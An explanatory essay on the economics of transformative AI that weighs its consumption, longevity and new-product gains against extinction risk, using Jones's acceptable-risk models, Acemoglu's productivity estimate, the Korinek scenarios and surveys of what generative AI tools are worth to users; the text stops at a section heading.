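# How large the welfare gains from transformative AI are, and how much catastrophic risk they could justify

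## How economists value income, new products and longer life

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising growth several-fold. It may bring higher incomes, new products and longer lives, but also catastrophe, which here means human extinction caused by AI. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

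AI could make people richer and longer-lived, but it might also kill everyone. To work out how large the gain must be to justify a given risk, economists use the tools they already apply to road barriers and air pollution. They express both the gain and the loss in one unit, welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. They then find the acceptable risk, written δ* (delta star), which is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. Deploying AI raises expected welfare only if the probability of catastrophe is below δ*.

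### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, misses much of the value people get from products. Suppose a patient would pay $500 for a course of antibiotics and the pharmacy charges $10. GDP includes the $10 but leaves out the other $490, which is consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. Statisticians correct for falling prices of products they already track, but they have no earlier price for a new product and no price at all for a free one.

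The omission may be large. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) used choice experiments to estimate that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and Facebook another 0.05 to 0.11. American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, so the smartphone improvements alone would be worth nearly a third of a typical year's growth.

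A country can raise its GDP by working longer hours or by investing more and consuming less, and neither makes anyone better off that year. People can also live longer without producing more. In their working paper *Beyond GDP?* (2010, revised 2015), Jones and Klenow combine consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life into one measure of welfare. They imagine a person who must live a whole life in one country without knowing whether that life will be rich or poor, idle or overworked, long or short. France's consumption-equivalent welfare is the factor by which American consumption would have to change for this person to be indifferent between living in the United States and living in France.

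In 2005 French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American level, and consumption per person was 60 percent. By Jones and Klenow's measure, French welfare was 92 percent of the American level. The welfare gap was smaller because the French worked less (535 hours a year per person, against 877 for Americans), had more equal consumption, and lived longer (80.1 years, against 77.4). The 3.5 percent difference in lifespan alone raises French welfare by about a sixth in the decomposition, because a year of life is worth several years' consumption.

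GDP is still a decent guide to how countries rank. Across the 13 countries with detailed household surveys, its correlation with the welfare measure was 0.98, although the typical gap between the two was about 35 percent. GDP is a worse guide to changes over time. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, income grew by 2.1 percent a year and welfare by 3.1 percent, and longer lives account for most of the difference. Jones and Klenow leave out illness short of death, so AI that cured depression or arthritis without extending life would barely raise their measure. They also leave out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and they apply one set of preferences to everyone.

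### What people pay to avoid death

To compare longer life or extinction with income, economists need to put a monetary value on the risk of death. They used to value a life by what the person would have earned had they lived. This method values a pensioner's life at nothing, and economists have largely dropped it in favor of measuring what people will give up to reduce their risk of death.

The resulting figure is called the value of a statistical life. The name can mislead, because the figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a known person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a woman willing to pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people like her each pay $1,000, they spend $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them dies that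 year. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million.

Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs differ only in danger, the more dangerous one should have to pay more to attract workers. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*. Researchers match each worker in a survey to the death rate for their industry and occupation, then estimate how pay rises with that rate after allowing for other features of the worker and the job. In American private industry, about 4 workers in 100,000 die on the job each year. At $10 million per statistical life, the average worker should earn about $400 extra a year for that risk. A worker in farming, forestry or fishing, where the rate is 23 in 100,000, should earn about $2,300 extra.

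A pay difference of a few hundred dollars is hard to detect in wage data, so the estimates vary widely. In the set of best American estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi report, the median is $10.2 million, but a tenth of the estimates are below $2 million and a tenth are above $19 million. Dorman and Boden call wage compensation for hazardous work a myth in *Risk without reward* (2023). If they are right, the wage studies measure something other than how much workers value their safety, perhaps workers' bargaining power.

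Evidence from outside the labor market helps only somewhat. People also reveal how much they value safety when they buy better-equipped cars, fasten seat belts or install smoke detectors. One study of how air bags changed car prices, cited by Kniesner and Viscusi, estimated $10.5 million, almost exactly the wage figure. Another, based on how states traded travel time against road deaths when they chose speed limits, estimated $1.5 million in 1997 dollars.

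Official numbers look firmer than this because agencies choose one and update it. The Department of Transportation found 15 wage studies that used the best data on workplace deaths, set six aside (two of them because their results were implausibly high) and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. The whole increase comes from inflation and rising incomes rather than new studies of risk. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (2025) gives the US health department's central figure for 2025 as $13.6 million, with a range from $6.3 million to $20.7 million. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on avoided deaths in its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying that its past valuations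 were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

The usual round number for the value of a statistical life is still $10 million. Jones multiplies it by a 1 percent risk of death and finds that avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 to one American. By this calculation, avoiding a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth more to each person than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. This is more reasonable than it may seem, because the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, and can be spread over a decade or two.

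This method is less reliable for large risks, however. The Department of Transportation warns that willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to risk once the payment takes a substantial part of a year's income. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) illustrate the size of this effect in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They took an early estimate that an unchecked pandemic would kill 0.81 percent of the population, with victims losing 14.5 years each, and valued each lost year at six years' consumption. Multiplying these numbers (0.0081 × 14.5 × 6) implies that people would give up 70.5 percent of a year's consumption to avoid the pandemic. The figure falls to 41.3 percent after allowing for the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. For risks of several percent, then, the calculation needs to include how the value of money changes as people get richer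 or poorer, because multiplying the risk by $10 million is not accurate enough.

### The value of a year of life, and the ceiling on utility

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first converts the value of a whole life into the value of one year of it. He starts from $10 million for a 40-year-old with about 40 years to live, which comes to $250,000 a year. He puts US consumption per person at around $40,000 a year. The ratio is 6.25, which he rounds to 6, so a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption.

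The general expression is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here c is yearly consumption, the utility function u(c) gives the welfare from that consumption as a number, and u′(c) is the welfare that one more dollar would add. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts a year's welfare into dollars, and dividing again by c converts those dollars into years of consumption. The ratio is above 1 because a year of life includes all of the year's spending, and the first dollars, which buy food, add much more welfare than the last.

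Hall and colleagues also got 6 from older figures, $7.4 million over 40 years with consumption of $31,000, but other reasonable inputs give different values. In his 2025 paper Jones puts consumption at $56,000 per person, which makes $10 million worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. Kearsley's official value of a life year is $604,000, because the health department gives less weight to distant years and so divides by 22.5 years instead of 38.8. That is nearly 11 times consumption of $56,000. A higher v means that people already have more to lose, relative to what extra consumption can add.

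The second step is to choose a shape for u(c). Jones uses the standard one in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The curvature parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets the value of being alive relative to being dead, which Jones gives a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the other term in the formula is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive constant every life would count as worse than death. The value of a year of life determines the size of ū. If today's American consumption counts as 1 and v is 6, then ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

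With γ = 2, the formula reduces to u(c) = 7 − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks toward zero and utility approaches a ceiling of 7. An American today is already at 6, so infinite wealth would add only a sixth to the welfare of a year of life. With γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, but it rises slowly as consumption grows.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Yearly welfare, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
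| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

Nobody has observed the values in the lower rows. The wage studies show how Americans at present incomes trade small amounts of money against small risks, which fixes the level and slope of the curve only at those incomes. Values at higher incomes depend on the curve's assumed shape, and the evidence on γ comes mostly from choices over much smaller changes than the ones considered here.

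With γ = 2, the formula also gives implausible results at low consumption, because utility falls below zero once consumption drops under a seventh of the American average. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations, so the formula, taken literally, implies that people there would be better off dead. This is a good reason to distrust it for very poor countries. Log utility, which Jones and Klenow used for their comparisons, does not have this problem at those incomes, because 6 minus the logarithm of 50 is still about 2.

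### Counting future years

Extinction would destroy future years as well as the present one, and AI's benefits would arrive over time, so the calculation has to add up welfare across years. It does so with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. At a rate of 1 percent, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 100 times one year, and at 4 percent it is worth 25 times one year. The yearly probability of dying, called the mortality hazard, reduces the value of future years in the same way. A person with a constant 1 percent hazard can expect to live 100 years. If welfare is also discounted at 1 percent, the two rates add up to 2 percent, and that person's whole life is worth 50 times one year.

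A higher discount rate can favor either caution or speed, because it reduces the present value of both the benefits AI would bring in fifty years and the centuries that would be lost to extinction. The effect depends on whether the benefits or the losses lie further in the future.

Government discount rates are a poor guide here. They apply to money, which is discounted partly because people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. The utility function already accounts for this. The official rates are also unsettled. The White House budget office lowered its rate to 2 percent in 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. It withdrew the new guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The health department's tables use 3 and 7 percent, which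 reduce a 40-year-old's 38.8 expected years of life to 22.5 and 13.5 discounted years, respectively.

### The acceptable risk

With these pieces the decision rule is short. Write U(without) for total discounted welfare if nobody deploys the AI, U(with) for total welfare if they deploy it and humanity survives, and δ for the probability that everyone dies. Death counts as zero, so expected welfare with AI is (1 − δ) × U(with). Deploying is worthwhile if

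(1 − δ) × U(with) > U(without)

The acceptable risk is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with)

In a simple case, AI doubles everyone's consumption immediately and permanently, lifespans do not change, and consumption would stay constant without AI. Every future year then improves by the same proportion, so the discount rate cancels and the yearly figures in the table are enough to calculate δ*. With γ = 2, welfare rises from 6 to 6.5, so δ* = 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent, which means accepting up to a one-in-13 chance of killing everyone in exchange for doubled consumption. δ* is 10.4 percent with γ = 1 and 5.9 percent with γ = 3.

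These are large risks for a doubling, and they are on the high side because the case assumes there would be no growth without AI. Jones's model includes that growth, and his cutoffs for faster growth alone are lower when γ is 2 or more.

The curvature parameter γ matters much more for large gains, the kind that transformative AI is supposed to bring, than for small ones. If AI raised consumption by only 10 percent, δ* would be between 1.4 and 1.6 percent for all three values of γ, because the proportional rise in welfare from such a small gain is roughly the rise in consumption divided by v, whatever the curvature. For a tenfold gain, δ* is 28 percent with γ = 1, 13 percent with γ = 2 and under 8 percent with γ = 3. The value of a year of life, v, matters for gains of any size. In the doubling case with γ = 2, reducing v from 6 to 4.5 raises the acceptable risk from 7.7 to 10 percent, and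 increasing v to 11 lowers it to 4.3 percent.

Longer lives add years to U(with), and new products add to the welfare of each year. Including new products requires an estimate of how much consumption they are equivalent to. The formula is the same whatever the source of the gain.

The formula sets the value of death at zero, which is harmless. Jones calls this a free normalization. He could have picked any number, because only the difference between living and being dead affects the choice, and he gets that difference from the value of a statistical life. But the formula has only two outcomes, survival with the full gain or extinction. A future in which people survive in misery, or under the control of AI systems they cannot remove, would need its own term, which would be negative if such a life were worse than death. The formula also assumes that everyone gains, so there are no losers to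 compensate.

A more disputable assumption is that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Any one person faces a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases, and willingness to pay for safety reflects how individuals value their own chances. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two risks should not count equally, and that giving weight to this feeling could lower the acceptable risk. The feeling has some basis, because if one person in ten dies, the survivors can mourn, rebuild and have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. The prices that workers and car buyers put on their own safety do not measure how much that difference is worth.

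## The view that AI's economic gains are ordinary in size, and what has been measured

Small gains can justify only small risks. If AI permanently raised consumption by 1.5 percent, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the acceptable risk would be about a sixth of that, or 0.25 percent (one chance in 400). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects a gain of about 1.5 percent over ten years. Other economists have published scenarios in which the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

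### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how small improvements add up across an economy. If AI makes one kind of work cheaper, the economy gains the percentage cost saving multiplied by that work's share of the economy. Suppose a company spends 2 percent of its budget on reviewing contracts, and AI halves that cost. The company saves only 1 percent of its budget.

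Acemoglu's calculation, first released in 2024, uses three numbers. About 20 percent of American job tasks are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do them or help substantially with them. About 23 percent of the tasks AI could do would be profitable to automate within ten years. The average cost saving is about 27 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists the research behind these numbers.

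Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6 percent of tasks. The 27 percent is a saving on labor, which makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain of about 0.7 percent in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Spread over the decade, this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year.

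Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the early trials tested AI on easy tasks. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, explains that an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple path to it. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers has neither, so AI has less to learn from and can at best imitate average human performance. Allowing for hard tasks lowers Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.55 percent. He still uses that figure and puts the gain in GDP at 1 to 1.5 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. The gain in GDP is larger because higher productivity also encourages investment.

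History gives this view some support. American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Shenk notes that electrification took 40 years and computerization 20, and that personal computers raised total productivity only modestly because firms used them for a narrow range of work. When technology makes some goods cheap, people also tend to spend a growing share of their income on services that have not become cheaper, such as nursing and teaching. Because of this effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, the economy as a whole can grow slowly even when part of it progresses very fast.

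### How the three numbers hold up

The exposure figure now looks too low. It comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of what language models could do. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same ratings and treat 20 percent as the low end of their range and 50 percent as near the high end. AI has also improved much since 2023. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, report that models can complete increasingly long software projects and that better algorithms make them about three times more efficient each year. They also cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That problem was hard, but mathematics has a clear test of whether an answer is right, which Acemoglu's hard tasks lack.

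The 23 percent figure is the weakest of the three because it comes from a study of computer vision. A vision system that inspects one product often has to be built for that purpose, which is worthwhile only if the factory is large enough. One language model can draft letters, check invoices and write code, so its developers can spread the cost over millions of users. But firms still have to fit it into their work, and they have been slow to do so. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks.

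Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving has held up better. Korinek and colleagues use more recent field trials and studies of leading firms to put the productivity gain at 35 to 57 percent on each task that people do with AI. This is equivalent to a cost saving of 26 to 36 percent, so Acemoglu's 27 percent is at the low end. A much higher estimate, based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, implies that people do those tasks about five times as fast, which is a larger gain than Korinek and colleagues use even in their most extreme scenario.

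*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different criticism, that the paper is presented as covering AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the largest ones. The formula counts savings on work that people already do, so a cure for Alzheimer's disease, or an AI that speeds up research in every field, would add little to its estimate. Acemoglu agrees that making old work cheaper matters less than creating new kinds of work, but he doubts that the industry is developing AI in a way that will create many of them.

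In July 2026 Acemoglu told the economist Tyler Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected but that useful applications had developed "pretty sluggishly" (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). He would raise his estimate "a little bit, but not radically". He added that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, made the future much more uncertain than usual. He would change his forecast considerably if agents led to applications that small firms could buy off the shelf within two or three years.

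Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and he doubts that such AI is near. His estimate is therefore a forecast that AI will not be transformative in the next ten years. It provides little evidence about how large the gains would be if AI did become transformative, and most concern about extinction involves transformative AI.

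### Why forecasts differ so much

Shenk found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. He contrasts Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18 percent a year, and calls this a 25-fold difference. The difference is much larger, because Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is annual. Even Acemoglu's highest figure for GDP, 1.5 percent over the decade, adds only about 0.15 percentage points a year, less than a hundredth of the growth in Korinek's scenario. At 18 percent a year, the economy would be about five times as large after a decade.

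Forecasters can disagree this much while using the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs and got a very different result. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues show how this can happen. They wrote the scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, and did not assign them probabilities. The colleagues include Charles Jones, whose model of acceptable risk appears above. In the table, Acemoglu's figures are for ten years and the others are for the beginning of 2030.

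| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4.6% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saved on each task | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total gain in productivity | 0.55–0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Total gain in GDP | 1–1.5% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
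| GDP growth in 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's forecast but arrives several years sooner. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as much work as in the modest one, people use it for three times the share of that work, and the productivity gain on each task is about 2.7 times as large. None of these differences is extraordinary, but together they multiply the total productivity gain by about 20.

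Investment then widens the gap. In the extreme scenario, high returns encourage people to build data centers and other equipment, so the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would without AI. GDP is 32 percent higher in this scenario. It would be 21 percent higher if capital were harder to add, and 43 percent higher if capital were as easy to add as possible.

Korinek and colleagues leave out two developments that could make growth even faster. Their model has no rapid progress in robotics, so AI affects only office and professional work, which employs 62 percent of American workers. AI also speeds up research only a little in the model, because research still depends on physical work, and they say their estimate of this effect is probably too low. The highest forecasts assume that AI will largely automate research. AI could then help design better AI, the number of researchers would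 depend on computing power instead of population, and growth could keep accelerating. Shenk reports no clear sign of this in patents per researcher or drug approval times, though both measures respond slowly.

The work that AI cannot do limits growth, however productive AI becomes at everything else. Korinek and colleagues assume that different kinds of work complement one another, so much more of one kind is of limited use without more of the others. Under this assumption, in a simplified economy where labor is the only input, making 5 percent of all work free would raise output by only about 11 percent, and making 30 percent free would roughly double it. People have a limited use for contract reviews, even free ones, and would spend most of the savings on things that still take labor. Growth could stay at 18 percent a year only if AI kept taking over new kinds of work.

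Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable expectation. This is well above anything Acemoglu predicts. At 4.5 percent a year, the economy would double in about 16 years, instead of the 35 it takes at 2 percent. Their forecast suggests that rapid progress in AI is compatible with ordinary economic gains, but probably not with a total gain as small as 1 percent in ten years.

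### What the productivity statistics show so far

The statistics so far are consistent with Acemoglu's view. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on total American productivity appears small. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Effects on employment are also small and mixed. The clearest effects are a boom in data center spending and higher prices for memory chips and software. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads the evidence more favorably, and wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the official figures showed signs of gains from AI.

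We can learn little from this disagreement about which forecast is right, because all of them imply a small effect by now. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With the productivity gains they assume for each task, this would have raised total productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Productivity growth is normally about 1 percent a year and varies considerably from year to year, so an effect this size, spread over two years or more, would be hard to detect. The three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Carollo and colleagues themselves expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

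### How to put a value on a free product

Productivity forecasts also leave out the consumer surplus from free or cheap AI tools, which is the value people get from them beyond the price. Economists measure it by finding people's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up a product. That payment doesn't include the product's price, because people presumably take into account the money they save by giving it up.

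Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored a way to measure how much people value digital products. Researchers offer each person a fixed sum to give up a product for a time, and the person accepts or refuses. A computer picks the sum at random, so some people see $10 and others see $100. The share of people who refuse each sum shows how many value the product at more than that. This is simpler than asking people to name a figure, which works badly because few have ever thought about how much money they would want for going a month without a search engine.

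The best versions of these experiments use real money. In experiments on Facebook, participants knew that they might actually have to give up the service and be paid for doing so, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Their answers could not change the offer, so bargaining was pointless. A participant who needed $40 to give up Facebook would lose out by refusing $50 to seem more attached to it, or by accepting $20 and going without Facebook for too little money.

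Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI tools, but with hypothetical offers. They asked American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw only one of seven possible sums between $1 and $500. The analysis covers 1,491 people surveyed in July 2025 and 1,908 surveyed in March 2026. People who had never used generative AI did not take part.

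| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average monthly value per user multiplied by 12 and by the number of users, which comes from a separate survey. It is about 0.6 percent of American GDP and 12 times the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a total of $183 billion from a third survey, in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the increase came from new users.

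### Why the average is so much higher than the median

To calculate the median and the average, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the share of people who refused each offer. The median is the offer that half of users would accept, where the curve crosses 50 percent. In March 2026 it was about the price of a sandwich. The average is the area under the curve up to the highest offer, $500. It was 11 times higher because a minority of users value the tools very highly.

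These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve, which implies that about 29 percent of users would refuse $100 a month and that these users account for more than 90 percent of the total value. People who use AI regularly value it much more than those who use it rarely, and people who use it at work value it somewhat more than those who do not.

The average also depends heavily on stopping the calculation at $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this limit cautious, because 12 percent of people refused even the highest offer and some of them may value the tools at far more. But the curve falls so slowly at high prices that changing the limit could produce almost any average. A limit of $200 would give an average of about $65 a month, and a limit of $1,000 would give about $200. With no limit, the average would be infinite. The $200 and $1,000 limits imply yearly totals of about $90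 billion and $280 billion, and the survey answers cannot settle which limit to use.

The growth between surveys is more reliable than the level, because the method was the same each time. The median rose faster than the average, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues give its 2025 value as $3.40 in some places and $2.27 in others. In a small survey in December 2024, the median was 52 cents. The total value can still be large when the typical user would hardly miss the product. Collis and Brynjolfsson put it at $97 billion for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

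### Other objections to the estimates

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because they dislike losses and partly because what they can pay depends on their income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have. This is a good argument for using it to estimate what Americans would lose if AI tools disappeared. It is less convincing as a guide to whether to develop more powerful AI, which nobody has yet. What people would pay to get that AI may be the better measure, and would probably give a lower figure.

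The survey answers were also hypothetical, and people who risk nothing may overstate how attached they are to a product. Any such bias probably affected both surveys similarly, which again makes the growth more believable than the level. The estimates could also be too low, because a year without AI might be more than 12 times as bad as a month without it, and because people may forget that AI is now part of the search engines and other services they use.

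People may also value a product that they wish nobody had. Suppose everyone in an office uses AI to write longer reports. One worker might need $200 to give it up alone, because her reports would look short next to her colleagues', yet she might be happier if the whole office stopped. If researchers ask how much each person would need to be paid to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, they will count her $200 as a benefit. To detect the problem, they would also have to ask whether she would prefer that nobody had it.

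This matters less for AI tools than it might for social media, because many of their uses have little to do with other people. A recipe, for example, is useful whether or not the neighbors have it. In the 2026 survey, 83 percent of users looked for information with AI and 55 percent asked for practical guidance, such as how-to advice or help with learning. But nearly half also used AI for work, where competition is more likely to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out harms such as addiction and lost skills, as well as benefits such as faster scientific discovery.

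### How much risk today's benefits would justify

The average user values AI tools at about $1,500 a year. As an illustration, at $10 million per statistical life, that benefit would justify a yearly risk of death of 0.015 percent, or about one in 6,700. This is nearly four times the risk in an average private-sector job in the United States, but lower than the risk in farming, forestry or fishing.

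For the median user, who values the tools at about $140 a year, the acceptable yearly risk is only 0.0014 percent, or about one in 70,000. People who do not use AI would face the same risk of catastrophe without this benefit. Dividing the total among all American adults under 65, including non-users, lowers the average to about $835 a year, which would justify a yearly risk of about 0.008 percent.

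If the risk came only once and the benefits lasted, many years of benefits could be weighed against it. Forty years at $1,500 a year would total $60,000 and justify a single risk of 0.6 percent, or less if future benefits are discounted. That is still far below the 5 or 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the survey Jones cites. If AI offered nothing beyond today's chatbots, its benefits would not justify a risk anywhere near that large.

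But today's benefits are a poor guide to those of transformative AI. People in the surveys were valuing a month of help with writing, searching and coding, with the rest of their lives unchanged. They could not value medicines that do not exist yet or an income several times higher. Economists also cannot multiply today's figure by 100 to allow for better AI, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already much richer, and because the value of a longer life cannot be inferred from the value of chatbots.

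Today's benefits are also mostly not at stake in the decision, because people could keep the tools they already have if developers stopped before building anything more dangerous. The risk of catastrophe should be weighed against the benefits that more powerful AI would add.

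## The view that faster growth justifies only a small risk

The benefits of today's chatbots would justify very little risk, but faster growth would be worth more. If AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, incomes would double about every seven years. In a 2023 working paper, later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), Jones calculated how much extinction risk this growth would justify.

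How much risk faster growth justifies depends mostly on γ, the curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), people should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or 3, so that utility has a ceiling, they should accept less than 5 percent, and even infinite wealth would justify only a little more. These figures include only the gains from consumption, and Jones gets much higher ones when AI also lengthens lives.

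### Running a dangerous AI one year at a time

Jones first imagines an AI that people can run for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone, so in this model δ is a yearly risk and not the total. People choose the number of years, T, in advance. To keep the problem simple, Jones then puts all the growth and all the danger at the very beginning. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), which is what a yearly risk of δ compounds to over T years. Survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) in every year from then on, where c₀ is today's consumption. Expected welfare is proportional to

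e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of use has a cost and a benefit. It adds a risk δ of losing the welfare u(c), so the expected cost is δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to welfare, so the benefit is g × c × u′(c). People should continue as long as the cost is no larger than the benefit. Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns the cost into δ times the value of a year of life, and gives Jones's stopping rule:

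keep going while δ × v(c) ≤ g

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. A year of life is worth six years' consumption today, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The benefit is 10 percent of a year's consumption, so people should switch the AI on. The size of the population and the discount rate don't affect this result, because the same people face the risk and enjoy the growth over the same future years.

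People should eventually switch it off again, because v(c) rises as they get richer while g and δ stay the same. It rises mainly because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, so they would give up more money to stay alive. Their lives are also slightly better, so they lose slightly more by dying. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises yearly welfare only from 6 to 6.5 but cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, so a year of life becomes worth more than four times as many dollars. v, which measures that worth in years of current consumption, rises from 6 to 13. With log utility, the value of an extra dollar only halves, and v rises from 6 to 6.7.

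At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the time to stop comes when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption afterward (today = 1) | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

With log utility, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption. For v to reach 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture Jones gave at Princeton, compares a 55-fold increase to all the growth of the past 2,000 years. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

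The one-in-three result surprised Jones, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* The expected gain is small relative to the risk. After 40 years of AI use, yearly welfare would be 10 for survivors, but the chance that anyone survives is 67 percent, so expected welfare is 6.7. That is only 12 percent above today's level of 6. Stopping after 20 years would achieve more than three-quarters of this improvement at a total risk of 18 percent.

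With γ = 2, the best length of use is 4.5 years, which raises expected welfare by only 1.4 percent. If the yearly risk turned out to be 2 percent instead of 1, the same 4.5 years would lower expected welfare by about 3 percent. Anyone who thinks utility has a ceiling therefore has little to gain from running such an AI, and would lose more by underestimating the risk.

### When people should never switch it on

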